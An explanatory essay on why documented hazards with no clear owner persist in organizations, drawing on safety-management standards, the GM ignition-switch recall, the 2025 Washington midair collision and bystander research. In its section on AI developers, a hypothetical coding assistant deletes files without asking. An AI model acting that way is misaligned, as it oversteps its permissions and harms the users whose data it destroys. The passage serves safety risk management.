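# Documented hazards with no owner and how organizations let them persist

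## What makes a recorded hazard unowned?

An unowned hazard is a danger that people in an organization have found and written down, but for which no one person has both the duty to decide what happens next and the power to carry out that decision. The idea belongs to safety management, the methods that aviation, nuclear power, the military and other high-hazard fields use to find and control dangers, but it applies equally to companies that build AI systems. At General Motors, a faulty ignition switch remained a hazard for years after the company's own staff had documented it. In US air traffic control, recorded dangers near Washington's airport persisted for years before the collision of January 2025.

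### The terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A loose stair tread is a hazard from the day it works loose, even if nobody trips on it for a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, similarly defines a hazard in its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an accident or incident. The FAA measures a hazard's risk by combining how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, so the same loose tread carries more risk in a care home than in a barn.

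A finding is the result of a test, review, incident or audit that calls for a decision. The finder is the person or team that discovered and recorded the hazard.

The owner of a recorded hazard is the one named person who must decide what happens to it and can carry that decision out. The usual definition is a little wider. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), an exact copy of the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". It is right to require both accountability and authority, but "entity" lets a whole department count as an owner. Software companies can use an even looser definition. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook keeps track of who looks after its files, databases and configurations. In that paper, an owner is a set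 of people, and an item is unowned only when the set is empty. A fault that belongs to a team of forty therefore has an owner under Facebook's definition, but under the stricter one it is unowned until a particular person on the team has to decide what happens to it.

The owner of a hazard does not have to be the person who caused or found it. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a review of research on code ownership, similarly distinguishes the author of a piece of software from the person responsible for maintaining it.

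The verifier is someone independent of the owner who checks that a fix works before the record closes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after existing safety measures are counted. The US military has dropped the term "residual risk" from its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. According to NDIA, an American defence industry association, it did so in response to a policy on when officials must accept risks. The standard instead separates the risk at first assessment, the risk during a particular event such as a test or a fielding, and the risk level the programme manager is aiming for. The change makes sense if "residual" leads people to put off accepting a risk until every fix is in, by which time the equipment may have been in use for years.

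Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to live with a stated risk for a stated time.

### The life of a recorded hazard

A hazard passes through seven steps from discovery to closure, and it can stall at any of them. Someone finds the hazard and records it in a register (a list of hazards, findings, owners, dates and decisions). Someone then assigns it to an owner, who decides what to do and either gets the hazard fixed or accepts the risk. A verifier checks the result, and the record is closed.

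Organizations most often fail to find hazards because information about them does not spread. Drawing on his research in nuclear and chemical plants, Carroll (2004) wrote in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* that people in most organizations either miss the events that could lead to an accident or deal with them on the spot, so nobody outside the immediate workplace learns of them. Plants that take reporting seriously soon have the opposite problem, a large volume of reports. A typical nuclear plant at that time formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90 percent of which staff would have ignored a decade earlier.

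A hazard record stalls when someone unfamiliar with the hazard could not make a decision from it. NDIA lists the core items of a military hazard record as the hazard, the mishaps it could cause, the risk levels, the possible and chosen safety measures, the current status, the verification method and any acceptance of the risk. None of these items is the name of the person who must act next, though an optional task adds further fields. NDIA's eight-element process, which goes from documenting hazards to reducing, verifying and accepting the risk, also has no separate step for assignment.

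A recorded hazard can also go unowned because it keeps being reassigned. On the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a bug marked "assigned" can pass to another person and become "new" again. Reassignment makes sense when the first choice was wrong, but an item that changes hands every few weeks has somebody's name on it nearly all the time and never gets a decision.

Carroll saw the most friction over the decision itself. Investigation teams at nuclear plants wanted to dig for causes, while their managers wanted recommendations that would fix the problem and restore control. Managers often stayed away until there was a draft report to react to. Then they sometimes weakened recommendations, folded them into other work, or refused them because of cost. Refusal is arguably the least harmful of these to the record, because someone has at least made a decision, whereas a weakened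 recommendation makes the hazard look dealt with. Deadlocked decisions can be escalated to someone with more authority. Under the FAA's (2024) guidance on safety issues that cross several offices, the lead office checks whether a dispute meets the criteria, then sends it to a committee, which sits below an executive council.

After an organization decides to fix a hazard, the original risk continues until the new controls are in place, unless managers pause the operation, according to the FAA. Interim safeguards are temporary measures that lower the risk during this period, when deadlines can slip. For its most serious issues, the FAA requires the lead office to report a delay with a new deadline and a justification.

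Verification is easy to leave out altogether. In *When to set VERIFIED in BugZilla?*, Schumacher (2004) explained that KDE, a free desktop software project, treated "resolved" as a bug's final state and did not use "verified" or "closed". This hardly matters for a misplaced icon, but it means that a fix for a hazard is judged only by the person who wrote it.

The usual mistake in closing a hazard is doing it too soon, after the fix has shipped but before anyone has watched it in use. The FAA keeps tracking a hazard until a monitoring plan is complete, and Mozilla lets people reopen a bug when the resolution turns out to be wrong.

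### Five forms of missing ownership

A hazard can lack an owner even though the register has a name in the right column.

1. No name. A note on the noticeboard of an apartment building reads "third stair is loose", and it asks nobody in particular to fix it.
2. Many names, or a committee. Five flatmates all know that the smoke alarm is dead, and each expects another to buy the battery.
3. A name without power or budget. The caretaker is responsible for the boiler but may not spend more than $50 on it.
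4. A name that lapsed. The contact for the faulty lift is a manager who retired in spring, or whose department no longer exists.
5. A name on paper with no sign of action. The minutes of four monthly meetings have "handrail: Peter", and the handrail still wobbles.

The first form can cover a whole class of hazard. *Risk Ownership Framework for Emergency Management Policy and Practice* (Young, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the flash floods and landslides caused by 282 mm of rain on part of the Grampians, a mountain range in the Australian state of Victoria, in January 2011. The state had no dedicated agency for landslides, so authorities had to take on responsibility for managing them afterwards.

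The second form is the most debatable, since some hazards span several departments that no one manager controls. Young and colleagues accept that ownership of natural hazards is shared, but report that accountability is then hard to maintain, particularly over long periods as roles change. A group can work as an owner if one member is always responsible. Facebook's on-call rotations, which Ahlgren and colleagues count among the most important kinds of owner there, probably meet this condition for urgent faults, because someone is always on duty. They work much less well for a hazard that takes six months to fix, since the person on duty this week can leave it for the next. A committee that meets monthly has no single person responsible, even for urgent faults.

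A useful check for the third form is to ask whether the owner can fulfil the role, which Young and Jones (2017) include in *Risk Ownership Summary* alongside who owns the risk, how it was allocated and how they own it. An owner who cannot fulfil the role may pass the risk on by default to someone who never agreed to take it.

Figures from Facebook give a rough idea of how fast recorded owners go out of date. Ahlgren and colleagues counted around 10,000 changes of owner over four months among about 100,000 data-processing jobs of one type. Part of that came from a deliberate clean-up, so the figure is not a natural rate of decay, and it covers software assets rather than hazards. But they also say that the right owner can change when a company reorganizes or someone changes roles, and that the best candidate may have just left the company. The same events can leave a hazard record with an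 outdated owner.

The fifth form is hard to see from the register alone. When workshop participants in the Victorian research mapped who owned what, they listed only 1 to 5 percent as unowned, depending on whether they were asked about the things at risk, the risks or the actions. Yet Young and Jones found no policy, plan or strategy for environmental or social recovery that extended beyond two years. People may well have believed that somebody else was dealing with it. Why such a belief leads to inaction is a question for psychology and organizational theory.

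### Four situations that look the same from outside

After an accident, "they did nothing" can describe several different failures. An unowned hazard differs from an unknown one, which calls for a better search, and from a concealed one, which calls more for honesty and protection for people who report. These categories can overlap, because a hazard that only one workshop knows about is close to unknown for the rest of the company, even if nobody meant to hide it.

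A hazard that someone with the authority to do so has knowingly accepted is also different from an unowned one, but official sources disagree on what counts as acceptance. The ISO vocabulary defines it as an informed decision, and accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. Under FAA policy, managers who learn of an existing hazard and let the operation continue have accepted the risk, even without a signature. This rule prevents them from claiming later that they were still thinking about it. But the policy attributes such an acceptance to "management officials and/or the FAA", which may not identify anyone in particular. Treating silence as acceptance would therefore make unowned hazards disappear on paper while leaving them in place, so acceptance should require a recorded decision with a name and an end date.

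Under the same FAA policy, a planned change cannot go ahead until a manager has signed for the risk, but an existing operation continues without a signature, so the default lets old dangers continue. When an issue crosses several offices, only the officials at the top of those offices can accept a high risk, so a team leader's decision to live with it would not count.

The last situation is a hazard with an owner but no known fix. The owner still has to manage the hazard, though its persistence can look like neglect from outside. When legal, technical or cost constraints prevent the FAA from reducing a risk to an acceptable level, its staff must document the analysis and the decision, apply whatever controls they can, and monitor the remaining risk.

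Four questions are usually enough to tell these situations apart:

| | Who knew? | Who could act? | Who had to act? | Who would have to answer for inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unowned hazard | Several people; it is on record | Often someone, perhaps far above the finder | No one person, or a person without the power | Nobody, or someone who could not have acted |
| Hazard nobody knew of | Nobody | Nobody yet | Whoever had the duty to look | Whoever had the duty to look |
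| Concealed hazard | A few people who kept it quiet | Those few, at least by speaking up | Those few | Those few, once it comes out |
| Knowingly accepted hazard | The person who accepted it | The same person | The same person, who has decided | The same person, until the acceptance runs out |
| Hazard with an owner but no known fix | The owner | The owner, in part: limit, monitor or pause | The owner | The owner |

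A hazard has an owner if the second, third and fourth columns hold the same name, and probably has none if the names differ or a column is blank. Young and colleagues use a related test with three questions: who is responsible, who is accountable, and who pays. Their test makes money more explicit, while this one includes it under "who could act". But theirs leaves out knowledge, and without that, an unowned hazard looks the same as an undiscovered one. Young and Jones found their own version useful but sometimes contentious, and recommended a well-run group discussion with enough time.

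### What an AI developer carries

There is less written guidance for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems from planning through to mitigation, using vocabulary from the same ISO standard. It leaves out recording, reporting, monitoring and review to keep the scope manageable, but much of the work of owning a hazard happens in those stages.

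Three kinds of item in a developer's records need an owner:

- A known model issue is an unwanted behaviour of an AI model that its developer has observed and recorded. The problem is in the model itself.
- An open safety finding is a result of a test, review, incident or audit that calls for a decision and has not yet had one carried out.
- A deferred mitigation is a safety measure that someone has judged necessary or useful and put off to a later date. Here the decision exists and the work does not.

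One problem can produce a known model issue, an open safety finding and a deferred mitigation. Suppose testers see a coding assistant delete files without asking. Once the developer records the behaviour, it is a known model issue. The test report is an open safety finding, because the company still has to decide whether to release the model anyway. A manager then decides to release the model with a warning and add a confirmation step in the next version. That step is a deferred mitigation, and it needs its own owner because the manager who approved the release may have no control over the team that has to build it.

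## How did General Motors and US air traffic control leave known dangers in place for years?

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition could switch off while they were moving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept a helicopter route close to a runway approach path near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport until an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there on 29 January 2025. People inside both organizations had recorded the danger years before anyone removed it. Investigators could hardly find anyone at GM responsible for deciding what to do about the switch, whereas an FAA order had required named directors to review helicopter routes every year.

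The fullest account of the GM case comes from Anton Valukas, a former US attorney whom GM hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He is an imperfect source on GM because the company hired him. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges, and federal prosecutors later described concealment that he had not found.

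### A switch below specification

In the late 1990s GM designed a new ignition switch to cost less than the old ones, fail less often and fit several models. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the original specification required a torque of 20 newton-centimetres to turn the key from "run" to "accessory". That is roughly the torque produced by a one-kilogram weight hanging two centimetres from the centre of the lock.

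A weaker switch can slip out of "run" when a knee touches the key or a heavy key ring swings. The engine stalls, the driver loses power steering and power brakes, and the frontal airbags may not inflate in a crash. GM's engineers took years to notice the effect on the airbags.

Before production began in 2002, tests of a prototype showed that the switch fell below the specification. The engineer in charge approved it anyway, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's September 2015 press release on its criminal charges against GM. He was Ray DeGiorgio, the switch's design release engineer, and Valukas found "no question" that he knew of the shortfall, as reported in Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). At this stage, one person was clearly responsible for deciding what to do about the hazard, and he decided badly. The people who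 later investigated the Cobalt, a small Chevrolet, did not learn of his decision until 2013.

GM fitted the switch to the Saturn Ion from model year 2003 and to the Cobalt from model year 2005, then to several related cars.

### The committees of 2004 to 2006

In 2004 and 2005, GM employees, journalists and customers complained that cars had stalled on them. GM's engineers knew why, and by 19 November 2004 GM had entered the problem in its tracking system. The Center for Auto Safety pointed to a passage in Valukas's report showing that GM had classified the first such entry as a non-safety matter. GM treated later evidence the same way. When an engineer's knee hit the key during a 2005 test drive and the car shut off, GM recorded his report as an annoyance.

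On 28 February 2005 GM sent a notice about the stalls to its dealers, but not to its customers. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), the notice attributed the stalls to the switch's low torque and told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. This was a weak interim safeguard because it worked only if a dealer passed on the advice and the driver kept to it.

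The next day engineers took possible fixes to a committee called VAPIR, short for Vehicle and Process Integration Review. GM had filled it with engineers from different vehicle systems to notice when a problem in one system affected another. Such a committee ought to catch a link between an ignition switch and an airbag, but the engineers investigating the Cobalt did not know of the link. The presentation listed two "best solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM closed the tracking entry without fixing the problem.

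The problem soon came back. On 4 May Doug Parks, whom a congressman later identified as the vehicle's chief engineer, asked for a plug to fit into the head of the key, which he thought was the only quick solution. On 17 May GM opened a new tracking entry, and the team decided on two changes in addition to the plug. New cars would get a key with a small hole instead of the long slot, so that a hanging key ring would have less leverage, and a stronger switch would follow in the long term.

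In the summer of 2005, the register showed a quick fix, a medium-term fix and a permanent fix for the hazard. None of them went to plan. The plug took months, and a dispute with a supplier delayed the new key until 2009. When asked at a June 2014 hearing who was responsible for carrying out the changes, Valukas pointed to the committees and said that "they didn't do what they said they were going to do" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

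In the U.S. Department of Justice's harsher account, GM rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The difference matters for ownership because somebody has to defend a refusal when the next complaint arrives, whereas a plan that was agreed to and then lapsed looks like progress.

In both accounts, cost weighed so heavily because GM had classed stalling as a matter of customer convenience. Its committees therefore compared the price of each fix with the benefit of fewer annoyed drivers. In June 2005, the company told the public that the switch posed no safety concern.

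At least one GM employee disagreed in writing. She was driving an Impala home at 45 miles per hour in October 2005 when she hit a pothole and the car shut off. The driver behind had to swerve around her. "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote, adding that she was thinking of a big recall and that GM should consider a switch that held the key more firmly. GM recalled that model in June 2014.

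### The nod and the salute

Valukas wrote that the Cobalt switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify an actual decision-maker (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He also recorded two expressions that people at GM used for what happened in those meetings.

Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone in the room nods in agreement with a plan and then leaves with no intention of following it through. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outward at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else.

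After a nod, the minutes show an agreed action that nobody has taken on, much like the plan of May 2005. A salute sends the problem to another department, which can pass it on again. The terms are witnesses' descriptions, and nobody measured how common the behaviour was. But when a member of Congress asked Valukas whether only the 15 employees GM had dismissed behaved like this, he said that a number of people on the committees had.

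### The part that changed and the number that did not

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars. He did not give it a new part number, so anyone looking up the part would have concluded that all model years had the same switch.

The switch had been changed without a new part number, which confused GM's investigators for years. Accidents in which the airbags failed were far more common in cars from before model year 2008 than in later ones, and the investigators could not see how a switch that had apparently never changed could explain the difference. The Valukas testimony treats the unchanged part number as a form of concealment. The change also did nothing to fix the cars already on the road.

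It also shows that one engineer could authorize a better switch while committees debated plugs and keys. A recall would have needed a decision much higher up, but GM always had someone who could change the part in cars not yet built.

### An inquiry that drifted from 2007 to 2013

In March 2007 staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, mentioned to GM people that airbags in Cobalts and Ions were failing to deploy. GM's product investigations team, whose job was to find the root causes of problems, reviewed the claims and decided not to pursue them. The job of tracking them went to field performance assessment, a division that dealt with potential lawsuits. An investigator there kept a chart of the crashes and gathered information for about two years, and according to Valukas nothing else happened in that time.

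The chart is an example of a record that nobody has to act on. An investigator kept it up to date as crashes occurred, but the assignment was to count the crashes, and the team that could have looked for their cause had already declined to do so. Valukas could not tell the committee who had given the investigator the assignment, though he offered to find the name.

People outside GM had connected the airbag failures to the ignition switch as early as 2007. NHTSA did not identify the defect, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes the majority staff's finding that the regulator had missed several opportunities. For some of this period, GM and NHTSA each held pieces of the evidence, and each could assume the other would pursue it.

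In 2009 a further report from Continental, an outside company, led GM staff to realize the switch might be the cause. The investigator asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had ever changed, and DeGiorgio said it had not.

By 2011 GM's staff knew there was a pattern, and the company's outside lawyers were warning that juries might award punitive damages because GM had left the problem alone for so long. GM began another internal inquiry, which lasted about two and a half years, until late 2013, according to Insurance Journal (2014). In 2012 GM also brought in a senior executive to solve the airbag failures, a congresswoman told the House hearing. He reported to Barra for part of that time, and she testified that he never mentioned the problem to her. If the congresswoman was right, the recall still came about two years after GM assigned a senior executive to the problem.

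In a lawsuit over the death of a young woman in a Cobalt, an outside expert working for her family took two switches apart and compared them. GM's engineers then understood that the part had changed, and The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) describes how one of them found the papers recording DeGiorgio's approval. GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM personnel, including certain supervisors and lawyers, knew by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. The law required GM to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five days, but GM took about 20 months. Some of its staff deliberately kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, until the company could present the problem in full. Meanwhile, dealers were selling used cars with the switch, along with GM's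 certificates that the ignition met safety standards.

### The recall and the count of the dead

On 7 February 2014 GM notified the regulator of a safety defect in 619,122 Cobalts and Pontiac G5s (NHTSA consent order, 2014). By March the recall covered more than two million cars. Barra testified that she had learned of the switch problem on 31 January, a week before the notice.

In June 2014 Barra told the House that GM knew of 13 deaths, and by September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15. *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (IndustryWeek, 2015) reports that the compensation fund GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The two death tolls are not quite comparable, because GM based its early figure on information it already held, while Feinberg invited claims and set his own criteria for accepting them. Even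 so, a company that knows of about a tenth of the deaths for which it will later pay compensation has a poor basis for judging how urgent a hazard is.

GM paid $900 million under an agreement that put the criminal charges on hold. It also added 35 safety investigators and created the post of vice president of global vehicle safety. Barra told the new vice president that he would have whatever resources he needed.

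### The collision near Washington

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, adopted its findings on the Washington collision in January 2026. Its chairwoman presented the full analysis to Congress soon after (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

At about 8:48 p.m., American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was turning to land on runway 33. An Army Black Hawk helicopter on a pilot's evaluation flight was heading south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

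One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff that night to split the two jobs. In the two minutes before the impact, he and the aircraft on his frequency exchanged 29 transmissions. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they replied that they had it in sight and would keep clear of it themselves. Because of poor reception, they had not heard the word "circling", which meant that the jet was going to turn towards another runway. About 20 seconds before the impact, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the phrase.

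Visual separation lets a pilot keep clear of another aircraft by eye. It had no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass close beneath an airliner without breaking any rule. Otherwise, the rules around this airport required airplanes and helicopters to stay a mile and a half apart sideways or 500 feet apart vertically. Controllers had come to approve visual separation as early as possible because it kept traffic moving on most days, while keeping the standard gaps would have meant holding helicopters back and sending some airliners around for another landing attempt.

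### What the FAA already had on record

The warnings in the NTSB analysis that Homendy presented go back to a near miss in 2013. Controllers at the airport also had a working group that proposed changes, but it had no formal standing and its proposals were turned down. A group like this can describe a danger clearly, but it has no route to an owner responsible for fixing it, and nobody above it is obliged to reply.

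Between 2018 and 2025, there were 4,067 encounters between aircraft within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet. Automated monitoring produced 874 risk reports, none of which was classified as a near collision. As with GM's labelling of its stalls as a convenience problem, the classification probably kept the reports from people who would have had to respond. In January 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. Until a definition exists, two offices can read the same 874 reports and disagree in good faith about whether there is a problem.

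In 2023 the FAA came close to deciding what to do about the danger. Potomac TRACON, its facility that guides aircraft towards Washington's airports, asked for a lower arrival rate, meaning fewer landings in a given time. The facility cited busier schedules and a changed mix of aircraft, among other reasons. Its air traffic manager told investigators that the request did not go to higher levels because it was "too political". The FAA denied the request without giving the requester feedback, in violation of its own review process.

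The arrival rate contributed to the collision. Potomac TRACON had agreed to leave four miles between arriving airplanes so that others could take off in the gaps, but a review after the accident found that the tower got less than that about 40 percent of the time. To make room, controllers routinely asked some arriving pilots to circle to runway 33, where the final turn brought them near helicopter Route 4. Flight 5342 was near the route because its crew had agreed to such a request.

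The FAA already had the technology to space arrivals better. A computer system for scheduling them had been in place at Potomac TRACON for at least ten years, and controllers had trained on it, but nobody had switched it on. In February 2025, the month after the collision, the project was on hold until further notice for lack of money.

The last warning came in November 2024, when an outside team checking the tower's compliance noted "a few occurrences" in which a controller told arriving airliners that nearby helicopters had them in sight and were keeping clear. Earlier checks had found helicopters flying close to arriving airplanes when neither crew had received information about the other.

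### The annual review

An FAA order requires named directors to review helicopter route charts every year, but nobody produced a record of a review. The requirement was better on paper than anything GM had for its switch, because it was specific and scheduled and did not depend on a controller complaining first.

The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not reviewed the routes regularly, although a missing record does not prove that nobody ever looked at them. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with three failings by the FAA: it put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, failed to review routes and available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

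The review mattered because it could have brought the warnings together. The near miss, the working group's proposals, the encounter data and the compliance checks came from different people at different times. A reviewer would have had a reason to ask for all of them, and the authority to recommend moving or closing the route. Without a review, each warning had to reach decision-makers separately.

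A missed annual review is also easy to overlook because, unlike a crash or a complaint, it produces no document. Somebody else has to be expecting it. The obvious remedy is for a second office to request the result by a set date and report if it does not arrive. The NTSB instead recommended that the FAA "ensure" that the annual reviews take place, which its order already requires. The recommendation is addressed to the whole agency, and the NTSB did not specify who should notice the next time a director misses a review.

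### What the FAA and the Army have changed

On 11 March 2025, before its final report, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 near the airport whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, and to designate an alternative route. By January 2026 it was asking for a safety assessment of the "remaining" helicopter routes near the airport.

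After the collision, the FAA also cut the arrival rate, roughly as Potomac TRACON had requested in 2023. The cut was temporary but still in force in early 2026. Limited use of the arrival scheduling system began in October 2025, with full use due by March 2026. Both changes came only after the collision, though people within the FAA had already asked for or paid for them.

The Army had made less progress. Investigators found that the helicopter had not been broadcasting its location to others through a system called ADS-B Out, probably because the settings had been wrong since the equipment was installed. Other helicopters in the same battalion also had incorrect settings. The Army ordered a one-time inspection, but by early 2026 it had not set up a recurring one, so the same error could return unnoticed. It also had not added information to its Black Hawk manuals about extra altimeter error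 when the helicopter carries external equipment.

In all, the NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

### Who had to act?

The four questions from the previous section give different answers at different points in each case:

| | Who knew? | Who could act? | Who had to act? | Who would have to answer for inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM stalls, 2004 to 2006 | Engineers, dealers and several committees | The switch's engineer for new cars; senior managers for a recall | No identifiable person | Nobody at the time |
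| GM airbag failures, from spring 2012 | Investigators, some supervisors and lawyers | The people running the recall process | GM, which had five days to report | The company, in court |
| Washington arrival rate, 2023 | Staff and managers at Potomac TRACON | Officials above them | Nobody who received the request | Nobody |
| Helicopter route review | FAA management knew of the risks | The FAA | The directors named in the order | The same directors, on paper |

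GM's stalls closely fit the description of an unowned hazard, but the airbag failures fit it less well. The engineers who looked at the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail once the key moved, so they didn't know about the deadliest part of the hazard. Valukas attributes GM's focus on cost to this misunderstanding, and a single owner who shared it could easily have rejected a new switch because of its price.

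The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputes that excuse. According to its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and GM had lost a court case that established loss of power on the road as a safety defect. The group seems to have the stronger argument. The employee in the Impala had no theory about airbags, but she could tell that a car that stalls in traffic is dangerous. An owner of the hazard could have rejected the label "convenience" without understanding the whole mechanism.

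From 2012 the GM case is a different kind of failure, because people who knew about the defect kept it from the regulator. Assigning an owner does little to prevent that if the owner takes part. An owner whom nobody checks can also be as dangerous as a committee. DeGiorgio had authority over the switch, and according to Valukas he used it to approve a bad part, changed the part without leaving a record and then denied the change.

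The NTSB found that FAA management knew of the risks near Washington. Under the FAA's rule on silent acceptance, this meant the agency had accepted them, but it had not made the recorded, time-limited decision that would have made someone defend the route. The FAA also had a motive to leave the risks in place, because visual separation and a high arrival rate kept a crowded airport running.

An annual review also might not have prevented the collision. The helicopter was above the maximum altitude for its route, the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be, and the controller was doing two jobs. A director could have reviewed the chart each year, seen no accident, and signed it again. For the review to help, the director would have needed the encounter data, a definition that counted hundreds of passes within 500 feet as a problem, and enough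 authority to move the route over the objections of the people who used it.

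## Why does nobody act on a hazard that many people know about?

The way an organization divides up its work, money and authority explains much of why a recorded hazard stays in place for years. In the best-known explanations, each person feels less obliged to deal with a danger when more people know about it. Experiments since the 1960s partly support that idea, but they also suggest that somebody usually acts, even in a large group, so the number of people who know about a hazard cannot alone explain why it persists.

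### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) wrote that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson was writing about blame after the event, but sharing responsibility among many people also weakens each person's reason to act beforehand. An engineer who is one of thirty people to have handled a report can expect little of the blame if things go wrong, and may have had no power to do more. Thompson pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that the people in an organization who knew of a defect may have been unable to fix it, while those who could have fixed it may not have known about it.

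Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organization, where one official can easily replace another. But if that excuses one person, it excuses everyone else for the same reason, and nobody is responsible. Thompson rejects the excuse and recommends describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage from BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but it is easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it is probably possible to identify who closed the tracking entry at GM, even though there is no good answer to who left the cars dangerous.

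If Thompson is right, responsibility should be hardest to trace where the most people had a say. His argument doesn't show how often people in that position fail to act, which is a question for experiments.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how students at New York University reacted to an emergency that others could apparently hear too. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion about college life over an intercom. Every other voice was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only the speaker's microphone was on, so the student could not tell what anyone else was doing.

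The experimenters varied how many other listeners each student believed there were. Of those who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85 percent went for help before his voice stopped. The share fell to 62 percent among those who believed there was one other listener, and to 31 percent among those who believed there were four. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

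The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. Nobody who held back for the first three minutes went for help in the remaining three.

Darley and Latané offered three reasons why people are slower to help when others are present. The pressure to help no longer falls on one person, the blame for not helping is shared, and each bystander can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. The last reason probably matters most for recorded hazards, because people can take an entry in a register as evidence that somebody is dealing with the hazard.

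A victim needs only one person to help. If each of five listeners independently has a 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, almost the same as with a single listener. Darley and Latané did a similar calculation and found that a larger group mainly delayed help. By 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all. After the first minute, help was likely whatever the size of the group.

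Half a century later, *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined 219 real conflicts recorded by security cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander intervened by making calming gestures, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, or comforting or helping a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in, so the victim usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. The odds of help rose by about 10 percent with each additional bystander.

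A recorded hazard is less likely than a street fight to prompt someone to step in. A street fight is loud and short, everyone can see whether anybody has stepped in, and a passer-by can pull two people apart without a budget or a manager's approval. A fault in a register is silent, and the people who read about it sit in different offices, like the students in separate rooms in the bystander experiment. The bystander research therefore gives a reason to expect each person to respond more slowly to a warning addressed to everybody, but little reason to expect that nobody will ever respond.

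### The volunteer's dilemma

A similar problem appears in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit a whole group, and links it to Darley and Latané's work. Suppose the light in a stairwell is out. Any tenant can replace the bulb at a cost c, and a working light is worth b to each tenant, where b is greater than c. Each tenant would rather replace the bulb than leave the stairwell dark, but would most like a neighbour to do it.

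If the tenants cannot coordinate, the standard solution is for each to act with some probability p that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b if at least one of the other n − 1 tenants acts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the two equal gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which works out as:

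(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If replacing the bulb costs a fifth of what the light is worth to each tenant, the results are:

| Tenants | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

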